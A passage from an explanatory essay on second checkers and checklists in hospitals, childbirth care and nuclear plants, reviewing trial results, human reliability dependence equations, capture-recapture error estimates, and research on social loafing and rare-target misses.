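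The observers also found that poor practice can spread when nobody challenges a senior doctor. One junior doctor admitted to inserting catheters wearing only gloves because a consultant did it that way and would not allow anything else. In the transformed unit, consultants had nurses watch them insert catheters to show juniors that the rule applied to everyone.

Feedback did not always have the intended effect. Staff in the transformed unit were shocked into acting when they learned that their infection rate was far worse than they had believed. Other units dismissed a high rate as bad data, or took a low one as proof that they had nothing to change, even when they had counted carelessly. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* says that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections during the programme, and that England set up a standard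 national surveillance system in response.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues attribute the disappointing result partly to the fact that English units rarely met after their initial training and many staff saw the programme as one more government order. They may be right, but a programme also makes less difference where staff already follow most of the practices. One of the researchers, Bion, had been the programme's clinical lead, which gave the team good access but also a reason to look for explanations that didn't fault the method.

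England's experience also makes other before-and-after results harder to interpret. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* reports that a programme in 192 Spanish intensive care units cut the risk of infection by 50% in 18 months. *Effectiveness of enhanced check during acute phase* describes a programme in which nurses checked how doctors inserted catheters and doctors checked how staff looked after the catheters. Infections in six units fell from 10.24 to 6.33 per 1,000 catheter-days. Both programmes may well have worked, but infections fell no more than they did in England, where most of the fall might have happened anyway.

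### A randomised trial in Brazil

In a trial published in 2016, Cavalcanti and colleagues randomly assigned half of 118 Brazilian intensive care units to a package built around a daily checklist. Staff went through the list together on rounds and set goals for each patient, and a colleague later prompted the doctors to carry them out. The list covered 11 aspects of care, making it much broader than Keystone's.

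Patients in the units with the package spent less time with catheters in their veins and bladders. Staff in those units avoided heavy sedation more often, set ventilators to give smaller, safer breaths more often, and rated teamwork and safety more highly. These were six of 20 secondary results. The researchers did not adjust for testing so many, and chance alone would be expected to produce about one.

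The package had no detectable effect on deaths. In units with the package, 32.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 34.8% in the others, but after adjustment the odds of dying were almost identical (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26). The interval is wide enough to include roughly four fewer or five more deaths per 100 patients, so the package may still have a worthwhile benefit, though not a dramatic one.

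### BetterBirth

The World Health Organization's Safe Childbirth Checklist lists 28 practices that birth attendants confirm at four points between the mother's admission and discharge. In a pilot in southern India, health workers followed these practices far more often with the checklist, according to *Effectiveness of the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program*, the plan for the larger trial that followed.

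*Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports on the BetterBirth trial, which took place in 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh. The researchers matched the facilities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the programme. Nurses trained as coaches visited for eight months, twice a week at first and then less often. They encouraged staff to use the checklist and helped them work out why they were missing steps. The programme provided paper copies of the checklist, but no drugs, equipment or clinical training.

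Independent observers watched births in 15 of the pairs two months after the programme began and again at 12 months, four months after coaching ended.

| What observers saw | Month 2 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Practices done, coached facilities | 73% | 62% |
| Practices done, other facilities | 42% | 44% |
| Checklist used at admission, coached facilities | 57% | 17% |
| Checklist used in the hour after birth, coached facilities | 74% | 35% |
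| Oxytocin given soon after birth to prevent bleeding, coached facilities | 80% | 54% |

Checklist use fell much further than adherence to the practices, so some habits evidently outlasted the checklist. But oxytocin use, an important practice, also dropped.

The researchers recorded outcomes for 157,145 mothers and their babies in the week after birth. In coached facilities, 15.1% of births involved a stillbirth, the death of the mother or baby, or a serious complication for the mother, compared with 15.3% in the other facilities. The confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't quite exclude the 15% reduction it was designed to detect. But the best estimate is almost no effect, and none of the secondary health outcomes improved.

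### Where the chain broke

In BetterBirth, staff behaviour improved but health outcomes did not. One possible reason is that the gains in behaviour faded when coaching stopped. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes*, found that attendants followed more of the practices when coaches had visited often in the past month, while the total number of earlier visits made little difference. Many attendants also received little coaching. Nearly every facility received its planned 43 visits, but the average attendant took part in only about 10, and a third took part in fewer than five.

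However, fading adherence can't be the main explanation. Semrau and colleagues found no difference in harm even during the months of intensive coaching, when adherence was highest. Barnhart and colleagues found no sign that more coaching led to better health.

Another possibility is that the practices were too weakly linked to survival. Semrau and colleagues reject this because each practice on the list has its own evidence behind it. That evidence supports the list better than it supports the score they used to measure adherence. Of the 18 practices in the score, six are met by having an object ready, such as a clean towel, a cord tie or a bag for helping a newborn breathe, and two more are met if the woman has a companion with her. Attendants could therefore raise their score a lot without getting better at reviving a baby. The observers also recorded only whether attendants did each step,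 not how well they did it.

Some of the most important practices also remained uncommon, even with coaching. Attendants cleaned their hands properly in only 35% of births. They placed 79% of babies against the mother's skin, but only 19% were still there an hour later. Adherence may have been even lower when no observer was present, particularly at night, since the observers worked only day shifts.

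Missing skills and supplies seem to me the most convincing explanation.

Coached attendants measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. The checklist helped them notice the problem, but treating it requires the drug, the skill to use it and often a hospital that can take over the woman's care. Semrau and colleagues measured few of these things, so this explanation remains unproven.

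In the Brazilian trial, too, better care did not reduce deaths, probably for a different reason. Intensive care patients mostly die of the illness that brought them there, and lighter sedation or one less day with a catheter can change that only slightly. Keystone's researchers counted infections, which were easier to reduce because disinfectant and sterile drapes prevent them directly and the doctors already knew how to insert a catheter. But the researchers never measured what the doctors did, so they could not show that the checklist changed it.

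A more recent trial suggests that a package can reduce serious harm in childbirth when it covers both detection and treatment of one complication. In 2023 Gallos and colleagues reported results from 80 hospitals in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania. Staff in half of them used a marked drape to measure bleeding after birth, and gave a fixed set of treatments as soon as the bleeding passed a threshold. The programme also included training, supplies kept together and regular feedback. Among women who bled heavily, 91% received the full set of treatments, compared with 19% in the other hospitals. Severe bleeding, surgery for bleeding or death from it affected 1.6% of all women in the programme hospitals, compared with 4.3% in the others. Nearly all of those cases were severe bleeds, so the trial provides much weaker evidence about deaths.

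## The arithmetic of adding a second checker

A first officer watching a captain and a nurse watching a doctor insert a catheter are both second checkers. How many errors they remove depends on how often they miss one, and on whether they tend to miss the same errors the first person makes. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have formulas for both, because they have to estimate how often operators will fail.

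The calculation starts with the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one attempt. If operators leave a valve in the wrong position on 10 of every 1,000 jobs, the probability is 0.01. Suppose a checker then looks at every valve and misses one wrong setting in ten. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *P-203*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), multiply the two chances. The result is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so a wrong setting gets past both people on one job in 1,000.

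Both numbers in this example are conventional. SPAR-H, a simplified method for nuclear plants, starts from an error probability of 0.01 for tasks that require a diagnosis and 0.001 for simple actions. It then adjusts for conditions, for example multiplying the probability by ten when there is barely enough time. Another simplified method, ASEP, assumes a fixed 0.1 chance that an error goes uncorrected.

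The multiplication is right only if the two failures are independent. If someone has swapped the labels on two valves, for example, the operator closes the wrong one, and a checker who reads the same label agrees.

### Five levels of dependence

The usual way to allow for dependence is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out a draft of the method for US nuclear plants, and the final version appeared in 1983. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that the second person fails when the first has failed. In the table, k is the miss rate the checker would have if the two people were independent, and the operator again makes 10 errors in 1,000 jobs.

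| Level of dependence | Chance that the checker misses the error | With k = 0.1 | Errors left per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.45 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.229 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.550 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 10.0 |

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's five dependence equations are all versions of one equation, a + (1 − a)k. The degree of dependence, a, is set at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. One way to read the equation is that the checker is bound to miss a fraction a of the operator's errors and checks the rest as well as an independent person would, missing a fraction k of them.

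At high dependence, the check removes 45% of errors instead of 90%. Making the checker more careful hardly helps, since halving k to 0.05 only reduces the remaining errors from 5.5 to 5.25 per 1,000 jobs. Even a checker who never missed anything when working independently would miss five. Lowering the dependence from high to moderate, with k unchanged, reduces the remaining errors to 2.3 per 1,000 jobs.

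Adding more checkers of the same kind is inefficient too. If each checker is highly dependent on the one before, two leave 3.0 errors per 1,000 jobs, three leave 1.7 and four leave 0.9, so it takes four to do better than one independent checker.

Ticking off items may also reduce errors more than adding a highly dependent checker. If Swain and Guttmann are right that ticking cuts checklist errors from 10 in 1,000 items to 3, an operator working alone with a tick-off list would leave fewer errors than an operator with a highly dependent checker but no tick-off list.

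Analysts have to choose the level of dependence by judgement. In one of Boring and Gertman's exercises, a supervisor reads an emergency procedure aloud while an operator carries it out, and the analysis treats the dependence between them as moderate. The equations also leave out cases in which one failure makes the next less likely, such as Boring and Gertman's example of an error that sets off a sound and so makes the person more careful at the next step.

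### Why two people fail together

The operator's and checker's mistakes can be dependent even if neither person influences the other. Suppose one job in ten is hectic. On those jobs the operator errs 5.5% of the time and the checker misses 55% of errors, while on calm jobs the figures are 0.5% and 5%. The averages are still 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. But because both people do worse on the same jobs, 3.25 errors per 1,000 jobs get through, instead of the one that would if their mistakes were independent. Something similar happened on Northwest flight 255, where the same runway change and missed turn kept both pilots busy.

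SPAR-H accounts for shared conditions such as time pressure by raising the error probability of each task they affect. In Idaho National Laboratory's *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) warn analysts not to count these conditions again as dependence. They attribute most of the remaining dependence to a shared mindset. People form an idea of what is going on and fit new information into it. If that idea is wrong, actions based on it will be wrong too, and a colleague who shares it will approve them.

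For this reason, Whaley and Kelly treat slips and lapses differently from mistakes. An operator who turns the wrong switch by accident still understands the situation, so in their view a later failure is no more likely than usual. An operator who has misdiagnosed a fault will probably go on making errors until something changes the diagnosis.

A mindset is more likely to persist when the same people act again in the same place, soon afterwards, and with no new cues. SPAR-H combines these four factors in a table. It treats two actions as completely dependent when the same crew performs them close together in time and in the same place, so it gives no credit for an operator rechecking a setting on the spot. Dependence falls to moderate with a different crew, and to low if time has passed as well. Whaley and Kelly tell analysts to depart from the table when they can justify it. They add that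 neither a new crew nor a long delay guarantees independence, because everyone in an organisation may hold the same wrong belief.

According to Whaley and Kelly, information good enough to change somebody's mind breaks dependence. In one of their examples, an electrical disturbance opened a relief valve at a reactor shut down for maintenance, and the valve stayed open. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes, after about 2,000 gallons of cooling water had drained away. Analysts later asked what would have happened if the operators had not realised they were losing water. They would have had 70 minutes to pump in more. In that time the falling level would have disturbed the cooling pumps and set off alarms, so Whaley and Kelly put the dependence between the two failures at zero.

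That may be optimistic. Whaley and Kelly also say that new information has no effect if people explain it away, and the crew could have missed the leak in the first place by disbelieving the falling level readings. A crew that had dismissed one instrument might dismiss an alarm too, at least for a while.

The same reasoning applies to everyday checks. A checker who measures the flow through a pipe learns something that the operator's valve label could not show. Similarly, a patient who names the site of the operation without seeing the booking form gives information that doesn't depend on the form.

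SPAR-H also limits the credit analysts can give to a series of checkers who watch the operator work. Analysts must treat the second checker as at least moderately dependent and any later one as at least highly dependent, unless they record a good reason not to. If the first checker is fully independent, the others have the minimum dependence, and k stays at 0.1, three checkers leave about 0.13 errors per 1,000 jobs, roughly 13 times as many as three independent ones would. Whaley and Kelly expect dependence particularly when the checker and operator know and trust each other and the checker has no form to fill in. Social loafing may add to the problem.

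### Where the weights came from

THERP's weights of 5%, 14.3% and 50% have no documented technical basis, according to Yang and Park. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

The error probabilities are somewhat better supported. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, explain that most of the handbook's figures are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants and that the ranges around them are subjective judgements. They advise analysts to use better data if they can find any.

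This matters because regulators use the results. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft NRC report, say that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainties have sometimes been large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. The table's figure of 5.5 errors per 1,000 jobs was calculated from an assumed 50% weight rather than measured. The equations are more trustworthy for showing that even modest dependence can undo much of a check's value.

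### An attempt to measure dependence

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from experiments. They count w, the number of trials in which a person failed the first of two actions, and m, the number in which the same person failed both. Dividing m by w gives the chance of failing the second action after failing the first. Setting this equal to a + (1 − a)k and solving for a gives:

a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

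If the answer is negative, they treat it as zero dependence.

Yang and Park's data come from student operators who raised a reactor's power from 2% to 50% on a simplified simulator. Professionals had also used the simulator but rarely made errors. For the eight pairs of actions in the published table, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

Each estimate is extremely fragile because it is based on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. For one pair, two of 15 students failed the first action and one of those two also failed the second, which gives a dependence of 50%. If either of those two students had had the opposite result on the second action, the estimate would have been zero or 100%. Every pair in the table had at least one joint failure, so the table could not include a zero.

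The choice of k also raises the estimates. Yang and Park used SPAR-H's standard 0.001, although the students failed some of these actions in a quarter or a third of trials. They had reason not to use the students' failure rates, which may already include the effects of earlier errors. But with k so low, the formula attributes almost every joint failure to dependence. In one pair, the second action had an overall failure rate of about 33%, and using that for k would lower the estimate from 53% to about 30%. The true value is probably between the two.

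A weak student may also fail both actions without the first failure having caused the second. This problem is specific to data that records successive actions by one person. A second checker brings different skills, though perhaps the same training. Yang and Park show how to estimate dependence, but their figures can't be applied to checkers.

Yang and Park also looked for factors that predict dependence, and call the results preliminary. When the two actions used different parts of the display, dependence was 26 percentage points lower, which agrees with Whaley and Kelly's view that a change of place helps. When the actions demanded different kinds of thinking, dependence was 28 points higher. They suggest this is because a diagnosis leads straight into the action that follows from it, so the two are effectively one task.

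### Two newer methods

The NRC published its own replacement for the THERP equations in 2021. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) describes how an analyst first looks for five links between two failures: the same function or system, closeness in time, the same people, the same place and the same procedure. If there are none, the failures are independent. If a faulty procedure is likely to cause both failures and nothing would expose the fault between them, dependence is complete.

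In all other cases the analyst considers how the first failure would change the situation for the second person, and discounts any link that would make no difference. Each remaining link gets a value d between 0.001 and 0.35. The chance of the second failure is then:

1 − (1 − k)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) …

With only one link, this is the THERP equation with d as the weight. For example, the method assigns a d of 0.3 when the first failure gives people a wrong picture of the situation. A checker with k = 0.1 would then miss 37% of errors, leaving 3.7 per 1,000 jobs. The NRC designed the method for pairs of failures during an accident, so applying it to a checker is only an illustration. The method's main advantage is that analysts have to name the reason for each value. If they name a shared procedure as the link, people know what to change, which they wouldn't know from a rating of "high dependence"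 alone.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, released a different method in 2025. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, explain that traditional methods search a plant's risk model for combinations of failures and assume that each combination is dependent unless analysts can justify otherwise. The search can produce tens of thousands of combinations.

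The EPRI method starts with causes instead. Analysts look for a plausible scenario in which a single cause, such as a misunderstanding shared by the crew, makes a group of actions fail. They then add that cause to the model as one event with its own probability. Engineers already model faults shared by several pieces of equipment in much the same way.

Evaluating a second check means asking what could make both people miss the same error. If the written procedure names the wrong valve on one job in 500, two people who both follow it will let through two errors per 1,000 jobs, and adding more checkers who use the same procedure won't lower that number.

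Analysts using EPRI's method still need judgement to put numbers on these causes. If they find no other important cause, they allow for the chance that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem. The recommended probability is 5 in 10,000 when there is less than an hour to recover and 5 in 100,000 when there is more. The tenfold difference reflects an assumption that extra staff will arrive and correct the error nine times in ten, the same success rate that ASEP assumes for recovering from errors. Peer reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of the technical basis for identifying shared causes.

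### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

All these methods need a figure for how often people miss errors. Ordinary checking doesn't provide one, because it records only the errors people find. Two people who review the same document independently can estimate this rate from how much their findings overlap. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

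Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors, reviewer B finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 23. Reviewer A found 12 of B's 15, or 80%. If B's errors are a fair sample of all the errors in the document, then A's 20 are 80% of the total. That makes the total 25, so two errors are still hidden. In general, the total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, which in this example is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

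With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the lists had shared 10 errors instead of 12, the estimated total would be 30, with five still undetected.

Dependence makes the estimate too low. Suppose the document contains 40 errors. Twenty-five are ordinary, and the reviewers find 20 and 15 of them, with 12 in common, as before. The other 15 come from a faulty reference table that both reviewers trust, so neither notices them. The estimate is still 25 errors with two hidden, when in fact 17 are hidden. Real cases are usually less extreme, but some errors are always easier to see than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, so their lists overlap heavily, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many errors remain.

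A primed check, in which B reads A's list first, distorts the estimate in the same direction. If the reviewers then have 14 errors in common instead of 12, the estimated total falls to about 21. They have found 21 between them, so the document appears almost free of hidden errors. If B simply copied 15 errors from A's list, the formula would give a total of 20, which would imply that no errors remained to be found.

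If the reviewers divide the work, the estimate will instead be too high. When A concentrates on the numbers and B on the wording, their lists will overlap very little. With six errors in common, the estimate would be 50. Most second checkers look for the same things as the first, and in that case it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by planting known errors and counting the ones that both reviewers miss. It could then use Yang and Park's formula to measure the dependence between the two reviewers. Suppose that A misses 20 of 100 planted errors, and B misses 8 of those 20. If B would miss one in ten when fully independent of A, or 2 of the 20, the degree of dependence is (8 − 2) / (20 − 2), or 33%, which is between THERP's moderate and high levels. However, the planted errors would have to resemble real ones, and no one can plant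 a kind of error that the whole organisation has failed to recognise.

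## Why two checkers often catch little more than one

When two people share a check, each often puts in less effort than they would alone. The second may also trust the first too much, defer to a senior colleague, or see the answer they have just been given instead of what is actually there. Both checkers are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones. The dependence equations combine all these causes in one number. Psychologists have tried to measure each cause separately, mostly in laboratory experiments with students.

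### Less effort on a shared task

The oldest evidence of social loafing comes from rope pulling. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, reports that Ringelmann found in 1913 that people pulled 7% below their potential in pairs, 15% in threes and 51% in groups of eight. Some of that loss could have come from people pulling at different moments, so in 1974 Ingham and colleagues had people pull alone while believing others were pulling with them. They still pulled less hard in supposed groups of two or three, but larger supposed groups made no further difference.

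Two people who each pull at 93% of their strength still pull much harder than one. Reduced effort matters more when two people check, because the second helps only by catching errors that the first missed.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) tested this in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. The 36 participants, nearly all students, did mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others learned that a crewmate at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's combined result would count.

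In 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 diagnoses, while people in pairs checked 85 each. Between them, the two partners covered 125. They would have covered about 137 if both had worked as hard as the people alone and had skipped diagnoses at random, so the pairs lost roughly half of the expected gain to loafing. People in pairs rated their motivation about as highly as people working alone, and may not have noticed that they were doing less.

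The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, which Cymek and colleagues take to mean that the second person did not improve reliability. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. But pairs were clearly ahead only for about the first eight minutes. Their lead then shrank because people working alone checked more and more, while those in pairs checked slightly less.

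The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured people's checking but not their ability to detect failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

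Loafing does the most damage to checks that one careful person could handle alone. Suppose one person working alone finds 89% of failures, but loafing cuts each person's rate by a quarter, to 67%, when two share the check. If their misses are independent, the pair also finds 89%, so the second person adds nothing. If one person alone would find only 50%, the same proportional loss leaves the pair finding 61%, which is still an improvement.

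Bertović describes a flight simulation from 2000 in which Skitka and colleagues got a similar result. Two-person crews were no better than individuals at noticing events that an automated aid had missed, or at rejecting its wrong instructions.

### Checking after somebody reliable

Most second checks happen after the first person has finished. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, had students look for 12 errors in a transcript-checking task. Some worked alone, and others believed that a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer was also checking the work, either before or after them. According to Bertović, people made fewer errors alone than when they believed there was another checker, and they made more errors when they thought that checker was reliable.

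A standard explanation is that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to affect a result they care about. If the first checker is excellent, the second will seldom find anything, so careful work seems pointless. The second has a reason to try harder when the first is poor. In 2011, Marold found that people put more effort into monitoring an automated system when they were told that their partner might be slacking.

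*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment in which Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see that the first made almost no errors. Over time, the second person checked less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone.

Bertović looked for the same effects among people who work with industrial inspection and did not find them. In one experiment, 29 people, mostly trainee inspectors, searched for flaws in ultrasonic images of a copper canister designed to hold spent nuclear fuel. Each did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing that a colleague would repeat it. Their results were about the same both times. On average they missed only one of 37 flaws, so loafing had little room to show in detection, but they also measured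 five or six flaws wrongly in each condition.

In the other experiment, 55 people checked an inspector's reports in which Bertović had planted 13 errors. Bertović expected people who were told that the inspector had long experience to check less carefully, but they did better than those who knew nothing about the inspector. One likely reason is that the supposed expert had measured about a fifth of the flaws wrongly, which contradicted the reputation. Cymek and Manzey's participants saw for themselves that their partner was good, which is probably more persuasive than being told. Everyone in Bertović's second experiment knew that somebody had already done the work, so it can't show whether that knowledge alone makes people careless.

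Position in a chain can also increase effort. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, analysed 302,576 swims in individual and relay races. First swimmers put in less effort in relays than in individual races, and later swimmers put in more, though only under certain conditions. A late relay swimmer can still win or lose the race, whereas a second checker may feel that the outcome is already settled.

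### Deferring to a colleague

A checker who notices an error must still say so. Bertović writes that people go along with others because they want approval or because they believe the other person's judgement is better than their own. Both reasons are stronger when the other person is senior, as with first officers who hint at a captain's error instead of correcting it. People of similar rank may also hold back out of professional courtesy.

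Laboratory experiments on loafing can hardly measure this problem, because participants mark errors on a screen, often for an imaginary partner, and never have to correct a colleague face to face.

### Looking at a defect without seeing it

*Lean back or lean in?* tested people who checked after a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record where people looked and for how long. Twenty-two students worked alone, and the other 20 received boards on which the robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first 240 boards but left out five defects in the last 80.

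People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people checking after the robot found 3.3. The miss rate was 15% for those working alone and 34% for those following the robot, which gives a dependence of about 22% in the equation engineers use. Yet both groups spent the same time searching and uncovered almost all of each board. The researchers suggest that people in the robot group kept searching as usual but took in less of what they saw, like a pilot who looks at a switch and sees its usual setting instead of its actual one.

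This is useful evidence because a supervisor who watched the two groups would have seen no difference. But it comes from five defects and a small sample, and the reported significance appears to depend on a one-sided test, which can detect only a loss. A two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold.

Loafing may not be the explanation, either. People working alone had 96 defects to find, spread evenly through the session. Those in the robot group had none to find for themselves until the last quarter, when they had only five. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they work alone.

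### Rare targets

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts how Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in visual search. Their participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women screened in North America.

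People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. People's ability to tell targets from their surroundings hardly changed, but the evidence they required before saying "present" rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. In a leading account of the effect, people also have a threshold for when to stop searching a picture.

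The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme effects, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. But the effect extends beyond novices, as radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from other participants.

If two people each miss 30% of rare targets, and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%, close to the 7% that one person misses when targets are common. In practice, both people become reluctant to report anything doubtful when targets are rare, so they tend to miss the same faint targets, and together they miss more than 9%.

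Checking in sequence adds another difficulty, because the first checker removes most of the errors. If one item in 100 contains an error and the first person corrects nine in ten, the second person will find an uncorrected error in only one item in 1,000. A good first checker therefore makes the second one's search harder, even if neither is lazy or too trusting. Pairs can make up for some of the low-prevalence effect, but not all of it.

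### Sagan's case against adding people

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Sagan gave three reasons, which Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested by simulation in *How a System Backfires*.

An added part can bring down the whole system. An extra aircraft engine makes it less likely that every engine will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Each new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. Similarly, a second checker with authority to change a setting can change a correct one to a wrong one.

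Sagan's other reasons were that guards would shirk because they expected colleagues to act, and that an organisation that felt safer would take greater risks. For checks, the second would mean that operators are less careful when they know someone will check their work afterwards. Bertović's first experiment tested almost exactly this and found no sign of it, although the task was short.

To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that nobody had data on how strong the effect was, and that the result depends heavily on the form of the assumption. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated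 under each assumption.

| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn's versions are more believable because it is hard to imagine six guards all doing nothing. Even under Sagan's assumption, two guards are better than one. Their disagreement matters much more for the fourth or fifth checker than for the second.

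Bunn also pointed out that extra people can make each other more effective. Guards at some US plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. With more staff, a plant can also require two people for a dangerous task. Bunn proposed settling the question with data from mock attacks, but acknowledged that guards who know about a test are unlikely to shirk during it.

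In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, adding guards could reduce security because of infiltrators. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse, but risk-taking alone did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it can't show that his hypotheses are true because it was built on them. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary of other critics, Yellman objected that Sagan had overstated the dangers, and Apostolakis objected that guards are not true backups for one another because one guard may be unable to do the whole job.

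Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when shirking would outweigh the benefit of adding another person. In Cheng's model, every member of a team suffers the same punishment if an error gets through, and each weighs that risk against the effort of looking harder. Adding people always makes each person less careful. If halving a person's miss rate always takes the same extra effort, an error is exactly as likely to get past ten people as past one. Extra people help only if each halving takes more effort than the last.

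Most people would find it much harder to cut the share of errors they miss from 2% to 1% than from 40% to 20%, so the model gives some reason to expect a benefit. It also assumes that nobody finds out who missed the error, but an employer can change that.

### Students in laboratories and people at work

Most of the experiments on shared checks lasted less than two hours and used people who were new to the task, and a missed defect harmed nobody. These conditions could bias the results in either direction.

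*Lean back or lean in?* argues that loafing may be stronger in ordinary work than in the laboratory, where people assume that somebody is watching them. Someone who has checked the same reliable colleague's work for ten years has also had far longer to learn that checking rarely finds anything. But people loaf less when a task matters to them, and professionals have reasons to care about their work that students clicking through simulated alarms lack. Bertović's trainees knew the trade and had been told that their work concerned nuclear waste, which might be why they did not loaf.

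The experiments are good evidence that loafing and inattention can cancel the benefit of a second checker, but they can't be used to estimate how much of that benefit a hospital or power plant loses. The evidence for the low-prevalence effect is stronger, since researchers have found it in professionals as well as students. But in most studies, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of pictures, well above the rate in cancer screening.

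### Feedback, blinding and planted errors

Of the remedies for loafing, individual feedback has the most direct evidence. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) compared 46 people who monitored an automated process alone, with a partner, or with a partner and a promise of individual feedback. People with partners monitored less than those working alone, but the difference was smaller when they expected feedback. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, people who expected feedback did about as well as those working alone, so pairs of them found more failures than one person did. They expected the feedback only after the experiment, so the expectation alone was enough to produce this effect. Conte and Jacobs likewise found less loafing when the researchers could trace errors to individuals.

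The timing of feedback matters when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every picture whether they were right made them more reluctant to report a target, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A summary at the end of a block of pictures had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on that came from one publication. A supervisor would probably do better to tell checkers periodically which errors they missed than to confirm each correct "nothing found".

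Hiding the first person's answer from the second checker removes the cue that leads people to see what they expect. If the second person repeats the whole task, they also see the errors that the first would have removed, so errors are no longer so rare. German nuclear rules require this kind of repetition for manual ultrasonic tests of the main reactor components. One inspector works for the plant's owner and another for the authority, and they compare results only afterwards. Bertović adds that the two often know each other and are likely to know what earlier inspections found.

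The evidence for blinding is less direct. In the robot study, people who saw no marks found more of the five defects, but they also believed they were working alone, which may explain the difference. Blinded checkers who expect no individual feedback can still loaf and leave the work to someone else. Cymek and colleagues put walls between the workstations and did not alert participants when a partner found something, yet people still did less in pairs.

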